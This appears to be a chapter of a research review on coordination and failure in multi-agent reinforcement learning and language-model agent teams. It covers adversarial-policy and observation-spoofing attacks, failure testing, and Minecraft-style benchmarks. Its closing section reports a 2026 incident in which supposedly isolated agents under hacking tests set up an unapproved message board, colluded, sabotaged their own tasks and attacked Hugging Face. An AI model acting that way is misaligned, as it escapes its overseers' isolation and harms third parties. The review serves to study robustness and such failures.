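The clearest experiment on adversarial optimisation is in *Adversarial Policies*, where Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for opponents that could beat agents trained by self-play in simulated robot contests. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Earlier researchers had trained the agents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps.

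Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for the result. The runner was part of the blocker's environment, as Pachi is in Gym's Go. The blocker could observe the runner's actions but had no access to its network.

The new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal one. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers tested the same blockers against a runner that could not see its opponent's position.

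| Blocker | Wins against the ordinary runner | Wins against a runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the blocker improved the runner's chances against a normal opponent but greatly reduced them against the adversarial one. Only the runner's view had changed, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

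The attack worked less well elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls down loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but the adversary did worse than a normal opponent against the other two. It also did poorly in matches between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the victim observes fewer numbers describing a four-legged opponent's body, which leaves less for the adversary to manipulate.

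Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training it against both kinds of opponent mostly avoided this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Repeating the attack on the retrained runners produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. They won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had at least removed the original weakness.

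The networks are small and old, and the runner and blocker are opponents rather than teammates. Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a contest, a perfect policy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a heavy defeat shows that the losing policy is flawed. In a cooperative task such as driving, even the best policy may depend on others behaving sensibly. The findings are still relevant to teams because self-play can leave serious weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't reveal, and ordinary partners may not reveal them either.

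### Misleading one member of a team

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team with QMIX on SMAC and then attacked it by altering one agent's observations. This is input spoofing in Manheim's terms. They first used a learning program to find which of that agent's actions would most reduce the team's reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. They then made small changes to the agent's observations that led it to choose those actions.

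The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to zero, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The victim observed 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the changes to them totaled 8.3 on average. The teammates' observations and policies were unchanged.

Much of this loss may have occurred because the team needed every member so badly. Lin and colleagues also report 3.4%, apparently the team's win rate, when the victim took random actions. An attack that makes one agent useless may therefore be nearly as damaging as one that makes it harmful. The second stage of their attack required access to the victim's network, which an enemy in the game would not normally have.

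*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares attacks on observations, rewards and actions. The attacks cut the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO teams from 100% to below 15%. Agents behaved fairly normally but failed to cooperate when the researchers altered their observations, and ran away from the enemy together when the researchers altered their rewards. The second result resembles goal co-option, with the researchers as the intruder, because the agents still acted as a group but pursued the wrong goal.

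More recent attacks need less access or reach more of the team. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests attacks in level-based foraging, the robot warehouse and StarCraft. One attack remained strong as long as it reached at least half of the agents. Choosing the victims carefully increased the loss by an average of 11.5% in foraging and about 6% in the other two. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an attack on one Stalker in a SMAC team of two Stalkers and three Zealots. Over ten runs, the new attack reduced the team's reward and win rate more than several earlier methods did.

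In that battle, as in some others, Ellis and colleagues' open-loop teams won as often as ordinary teams while seeing almost nothing. An ordinary team can therefore lose because of false information it may hardly have needed. The open-loop team would be much harder to mislead this way, much as the runner that could not see its opponent was safe from the adversarial blocker. But it would also fail from random starts, so withholding observations is not a practical defence.

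All of these attacks search for the worst case, so they show how much damage an attacker with the necessary access could do, but not how often a team would fail if nobody attacked it.

They also test one weakness at a time, as did most of the simulations that safety researchers had built by 2020. TanksWorld, a simulated tank battle introduced that year, combines competing objectives, teams of people and machines, and opposing groups of agents. Its developers considered the earlier simulations too simple or too narrow. They left baseline results for later work, so their paper describes an environment for finding failures but reports none.

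### DisQ: searching for failures without an attacker

A team can also fail when all its observations are correct. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method for finding such cases called DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values". It is for agents trained with Q-learning, each of which estimates the total reward that will follow from each action it could take. DisQ is based on the assumption that agents who share a reward should expect roughly the same total from the same state. A large difference suggests incompatible expectations.

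Let Vᵢ be agent i's estimate for its best available action, given what it observes. The gap in state s is the sum of the differences between every pair of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ|, with each pair counted once.

If three agents expect totals of −40, −42 and −55, the gap is the sum of the pairwise differences, 2 + 15 + 13 = 30.

1. The tester runs 25 ordinary episodes, measures the gap at the start of each, and sets a threshold that about 90% of the gaps fall below.
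2. A program proposes a new starting state. It can do this at random or by genetic search, which combines and slightly changes the starting positions that have led to the lowest rewards so far.
3. Each agent's network estimates the total reward from that state, and the program calculates the gap.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the team plays the episode. If not, the program skips that state and proposes another.

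Skipping a state avoids simulating a whole episode. In one case that Gross and colleagues examined, two agents' estimates of the total reward were both around −40 but differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. The team's actual total was −83.

#### Four environments

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ on two particle tasks, cooperative navigation and speaker and listener, and on two grid games. In Coin Collector, agents gather as many coins as they can in a limited time. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals him. In each environment, they tested one team whose agents shared a network and another whose agents had separate networks. They limited each method to 1,000 episodes and repeated the test 25 times.

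An episode counted as a failure if its reward was no higher than the 5th percentile of rewards in randomly chosen episodes for the same team. For each method, the table shows the percentage of the episodes it ran that failed. The first figure in each cell is for a shared network and the second is for separate networks.

| Environment | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
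| Speaker and listener | 5.0 / 5.0 | 10.9 / 11.4 | 8.0 / 10.8 | 18.2 / 22.7 |
| Navigation, 2 agents | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 15.0 | 7.6 / 20.3 |
| Navigation, 3 agents | 5.0 / 5.0 | 3.4 / 8.4 | 20.7 / 13.0 | 5.9 / 11.7 |
| Coin Collector | 8.6 / 5.6 | 13.2 / 5.2 | 15.3 / 6.7 | 25.0 / 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | 5.2 / 5.9 | 4.6 / 5.9 | 5.7 / 6.4 | 5.2 / 5.5 |

(The random rate in Coin Collector is above 5% because many episodes tied at the cutoff.)

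DisQ worked best in the speaker and listener task. With separate networks, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. Average reward was 57.0% lower than in random testing, although the paper's summary of the results gives 36.2% as the largest drop. In navigation with separate networks, DisQ raised the failure rate of random testing for every team size from two to six agents.

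DisQ did not help in every test. With three navigating agents that shared a network, random testing found failures less often when DisQ was added, and genetic search did far better without it. DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies. Genetic search without DisQ also found more failures in total in every configuration, because it ran every state it proposed. DisQ is therefore most useful when episodes take a lot of computation to run.

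The estimates also need to be accurate. When Gross and colleagues tested partly trained navigation agents with a shared network, random testing often found failures less frequently with DisQ than without it.

#### Are these coordination failures?

A low reward does not show why a team did badly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cutoff cannot distinguish a coordination failure from one agent acting poorly. The cutoff is also set relative to each team's own results, so random testing finds about as many "failures" in a bad team as in a good one.

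As a check, the researchers looked for visible signs of poor coordination. In two-agent navigation with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of the failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Collisions were more common in failed episodes, but many failed episodes had none.

The same check casts doubt on the strongest result. In the speaker and listener task, the listener finished closest to a wrong landmark in about 99% of the failures and 64% of the other episodes. The overall rate was about 66%, almost exactly the two thirds expected from a listener that ignores the speaker when there are three landmarks, so these agents had apparently not learned to communicate. The speaker sees only the colour of the goal, so its starting estimate has only three possible values, and the gap depends mostly on the listener's estimate for the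 layout. DisQ may therefore have been selecting layouts in which a wrong guess loses an especially large amount of reward, rather than states in which communication that normally works fails.

Two agents that observe different things can have different expectations without either being wrong. If they share a network, their expectations can differ only because their observations differ.

#### What the first state leaves out

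DisQ checks only the starting state, and many problems develop later. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 navigation episodes with two separately trained agents and found 291 failures. The gap was above the threshold at the start of 22.3% of these, rose above it only later in 59.5%, and never exceeded it in 18.2%. Monitoring the gap throughout an episode would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms, since the gap exceeded the threshold at some point in 37.6% of successful episodes.

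In Knight Wizard Zombies, most failures did not produce a large gap. The agents' starting positions accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7.0% in two-agent navigation, so no method that selects starting positions could have achieved much.

DisQ also needs a separate value estimate from each agent. COMA and the usual form of MAPPO train a single critic for the whole team, so they have no separate estimates to compare. The tester must also be able to read the estimates. Developers can do this with their own team before releasing it, but not with another developer's agent that reveals only its actions.

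## Language-model agents in experiments and in a real incident

DisQ compares estimates of reward inside the agents' networks. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, has no such estimates, but it can write out its plans. To turn one into an agent, researchers add software that describes the game as text, prompts the model for its next action, and carries out the command it writes. The agent's policy depends on its written instructions as well as its network, so an experimenter can change the policy by adding a sentence.

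Most of the agents in the earlier experiments began by acting at random and learned from the task's reward, whereas a language model already writes fluent English and probably knows something about Minecraft from its training text. In the speaker and listener task, a pair of agents had to agree on a code for three colours before it could do well, but two language models can use the word "red". Each still has to work out what the other needs to be told, and they can misunderstand each other, ask questions or break a promise.

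This background makes the results harder to interpret. Copies of one model share tendencies, much as StarCraft units with shared weights do, so they may divide the work sensibly without responding to each other. An agent may also have already learned a recipe that the experimenter hides from it.

Most of the agents below also had no training on the task's reward, although language-model agents can be trained that way. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes language-model agents trained for joint tasks in Minecraft and elsewhere. One of the methods it compares uses a centralised critic, as MADDPG did.

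### Cooking, crafting and building in Minecraft

*Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MINDcraft platform and MineCollab, a benchmark built on it. MINDcraft controls Minecraft characters through Mineflayer, a JavaScript library for programming them, rather than through Malmo. It gives each agent 47 ready-made commands. A single command can hand four logs to a named player, so the agent doesn't have to plan each step of the walk to that player.

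The agents talk in free text, but the designers decided how conversations work. Only two agents can talk at once, and the conversation pauses while both are busy with other actions. An agent can also ignore a message or end the conversation. MineCollab has three kinds of task, for teams of two to five:

- In **cooking** tasks, the agents gather ingredients and make a set of dishes.
- In **crafting** tasks, they start with different materials and combine them into an object such as a bookshelf.
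- In **construction** tasks, they follow a blueprint. One agent may have the stone and the tools to work it, while the other has the wood.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 64% of the cooking tasks and 47% of the crafting tasks. It scored 36% in construction, which is graded by how closely the building matches the blueprint. GPT-4o scored 40% in cooking, 17% in crafting and 31% in construction. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are out of date, but the experiments also varied the tasks in ways that remain informative.

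In one variation, some agents lacked the plan for their own task. In a cooking task, one agent had the recipe for a baked potato but had to make the cake, while its partner had the cake recipe. In crafting, the researchers withheld the instructions from some agents. Success fell for every model when agents had to pass on detailed plans. White and colleagues give the drop as up to 15% in their summary and over 15% elsewhere. Some agents never asked for the missing plan, and others received it but failed to carry it out. Having to communicate may hurt performance more than these figures suggest, since a model that already knows how to make a cake doesn't need to ask.

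In cooking and crafting, success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. Larger teams may have more to make, and a run succeeds only if the team finishes everything. Suppose each agent adds one dish and the dishes succeed independently. A pair that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 95% chance with each dish, so five agents should succeed about 77% of the time. The extra dishes alone would not explain a fall to below 30%. White and colleagues attribute much of the drop to agents making the same dish twice, using up shared ingredients and getting in each other's way. In construction, agents sometimes tore down a layer of stone that a teammate had just placed.

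The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate successful runs by a larger model. Its crafting score rose from zero to 28%, above GPT-4o's.

#### Acting before time runs out

*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that adds time pressure. In its 634 tasks, two to eight agents that differ in speed, eyesight, health or tools build a shelter before a flood or avalanche arrives, mine blocks that soon vanish, or fight a monster. All four researchers work at Microsoft Research Asia, but they too used Mineflayer rather than Microsoft's own Malmo.

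The benchmark can run in real time or wait for the models at every step, so researchers can distinguish bad planning from slow replies. In real time, slow replies often caused the team to fail. One model planning for the whole team did better than agents that planned separately, but worse than a hand-written program with access to the full state of the world.

Yi and colleagues also estimate whether a task needs a team. They take the time the most capable agent would need to do all the work alone and divide it by the time allowed. A value above 1 means no agent could finish alone in time. The three new kinds of task average between 1.11 and 1.42, while MineCollab's cooking and crafting tasks average 1.87 and 1.76. For MineCollab's construction tasks they report a value of 0, which is hard to reconcile with White and colleagues' account that no agent starts with everything it needs.

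### A stag hunt with a stand-in for a person

Trials with people are expensive, so Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, asked whether a language model could take a person's place. They wrote their own stag hunt for PettingZoo, so this experiment does have a link to Gym. Two hunters share a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two hares. Catching the stag together earns 5 points and catching a hare earns 1. The stag-hunt threshold is therefore 1/5, as in Mob Chase. (The paper's payoff formula seems to give the point to the wrong hunter when only one goes for the stag.)

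In the first experiment, the models received four distances, from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare, and had to answer "stag" or "hare". The 15 layouts came from an earlier study in which 30 people and two experts in game theory had made the same choice. Justus and Baber measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two people agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

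The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.60 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58, while the 30 people scored 0.07. Justus and Baber count the models' consistency with the experts as a success, but it is closer to a failure if the aim is to imitate ordinary players, who hardly agreed with the experts at all.

Adding "You are risk averse" or "You are risk seeking" to the instructions moved the models' choices in the expected direction. This method can produce different partners without training any of them, but the experimenter has to think of each type in advance, as with the Focused and Random partners in Pig Chase.

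In the last experiment, the models moved a hunter one square at a time, and ten people played the same game for comparison. Justus and Baber judged the routes similar, but they compared them by eye. The other hunter followed a script and couldn't talk, so the experiment tested whether a model moves like a person rather than whether it can cooperate with one. Both models are from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

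### Language models beside trained agents

The survival game Alem, mentioned earlier for its trained policies, allows a more direct comparison. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built it on Craftax-Coop, which uses JaxMARL's interface. Alem has no direct connection to Malmo or Gym.

Alem keeps the Miner, Forager and Warrior roles from Craftax-Coop, but any agent can attempt any job. On the hardest setting, an agent working outside its role succeeds only 10% of the time. Each episode draws a new set of coordination tasks. Some require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step, while others require one agent to finish what another has started before a countdown ends. Some tasks are small stag hunts. Because the requirements change between episodes, a team can't rely on a memorised routine,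 as it could in SMAC.

At each step, every language model receives text describing the rules, its surroundings, its legal actions, and its last eight observations and actions. It can send messages to its teammates and keep private notes. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that teams earned on the hardest setting. Each language-model row except the average is for a team of three copies of one model.

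| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

Gemini matched the trained agents without practice at the game. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Gemini received written rules and could send free text. The trained agents had to discover the rules by trial and error and chose from a fixed set of messages. The human team reached its score in 455 of a possible 10,000 steps.

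GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as Gemini on ordinary tasks but earned less than a quarter as much from coordination. A model that plays the game well can therefore still coordinate poorly, even with copies of itself.

Tessera and colleagues then removed the message channel. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. The task and the model stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the agents' messages helped them coordinate. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7 on coordination when it received only the rules of Craftax, the original game, and 8.8 when it also received Alem's coordination rules and prompts about nearby tasks.

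#### Teams of different models

The researchers also tried six teams that combined different models. All six scored lower on coordination than the average of the same models playing with copies of themselves, with a mean gap of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six did better on ordinary tasks.

A weak member may explain some of this, because a task that needs all three agents can fail if one of them is late. But it cannot easily explain the result for the team of Gemini and two Gemma models, which scored 5.0 with Gemini as the Warrior. Even the weakest of the three models had scored 8.8 in a team of its own copies. When the models swapped roles and Gemini became the Miner, the score rose to 8.6. The models may plan and communicate differently, but most of these teams played only ten episodes, and Tessera and colleagues call the results initial evidence.

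### Larger teams in AgentWorld

The newest of these benchmarks is *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). It uses Kaetram, an open-source engine for online role-playing games, rather than Malmo or Gym, and Shu, Zhang and colleagues wrote their own layer of 13 commands. The benchmark has 100 main tasks for three to 20 agents, who take turns and can coordinate only through chat. Teams have between 25 and 55 rounds, depending on the task. In one task, ten agents with different skills and equipment have to mine ore, smelt it and forge weapons.

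Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the main tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. All four are smaller, cheaper models in their families, so the results don't show the limits of the strongest systems. Common problems included agents keeping important information to themselves, doing work outside their roles and losing track of the shared plan.

Shu and colleagues also score a team by the share of its actions that contributed to completing the task. A language model traces back from the action that completed the task to the earlier actions that made it possible. If a lumberjack gives logs to a carpenter who makes the required item, both actions count. In a three-agent example, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44%.

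The average for Gemini 3 Flash was 0.320, and Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of the agents' actions contributed. But a failed task scores zero by definition, however useful the agents' actions were. If the average covers all 100 tasks, successful runs must have averaged 0.320/0.52, or about 62%. The same calculation gives between 57% and 65% for the other three models. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they succeeded, and less in the share of actions that contributed to their successful runs.

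| Experiment | Software | Agents | Communication | Link to the 2016 platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCollab | Minecraft with Mineflayer | 2–5 | Text, two agents at a time | Same game as Malmo, different software |
| Timed Minecraft tasks | Minecraft with Mineflayer | 2–8 | Messages between agents | Same game as Malmo, different software |
| Grid stag hunt | PettingZoo | 2, one of them scripted | None | An interface similar to Gym's |
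| Alem | Craftax-Coop | 3 | Text to all teammates | No direct link |
| AgentWorld | Kaetram | 3–20 | Text chat | None |

### Failures in working teams

People also use teams of language models for practical work such as programming, with one model writing the code, for example, and another checking it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven systems of this kind. Human experts studied 150 traces to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the rest. The list has three main classes:

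- **System design problems** made up 44.2% of the failures. Agents ignored their instructions, repeated steps or did not recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents** made up 32.3%. Agents withheld information, ignored each other's advice or failed to ask when something was unclear.
- **Verification problems** made up 23.5%. The team stopped too early or did not check its work properly.

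Only the middle category is mainly about how agents deal with each other. An agent working alone could also repeat a step or forget to check its answer, so a team's failure is not necessarily a coordination failure. The percentages are each category's share of the failures and don't measure how often teams fail.

Using a model to label the traces adds uncertainty. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models judged the same results using the same definitions and sometimes gave different reasons for a team's failure. The models had only the final response and the correct answer, so a model that can read the whole trace may do better.

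A sample of 150 traces is probably enough to find the main classes of failure but not every rare one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests this with 3,211 failed runs and its own list of labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories but only about 81% of the 26 most detailed labels, and samples of 500 contained about 95%. Poor sharing of information was one of the rarest labels, although White and colleagues found that communication was a major obstacle in MineCollab. The mix of failures evidently depends on the tasks and on how researchers define the categories.

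### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR's records missed a small part of the activity, and METR relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the rest.

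In experiments on Malmo, Gym and TorchCraft, the designer normally fixes who the agents are, how they can communicate and what they can do. Malmo's agents can chat only if the mission file gives them the command. The newer benchmarks let agents say anything, but the designers still provide the channel. OpenAI's agents found a channel for themselves. When Mordatch and Abbeel's agents lost their symbols, they also found substitutes, but only among the actions the researchers had provided.

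Better coordination earns a higher score in MineCollab or Alem, but a high score doesn't show whether agents will avoid coordinating when they are supposed to work alone. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were supposed to work alone coordinated, which let them do things that none could have managed separately. METR reports that some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, in order to gather information for the group. This resembles what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, except that the agents were meant to be isolated rather than to compete.

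One incident shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. Although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, the share that joined the board is not a reliable estimate of how likely an agent is to do so elsewhere, because the agents' decisions were not independent. The later ones could join only because an earlier one had set up the board.
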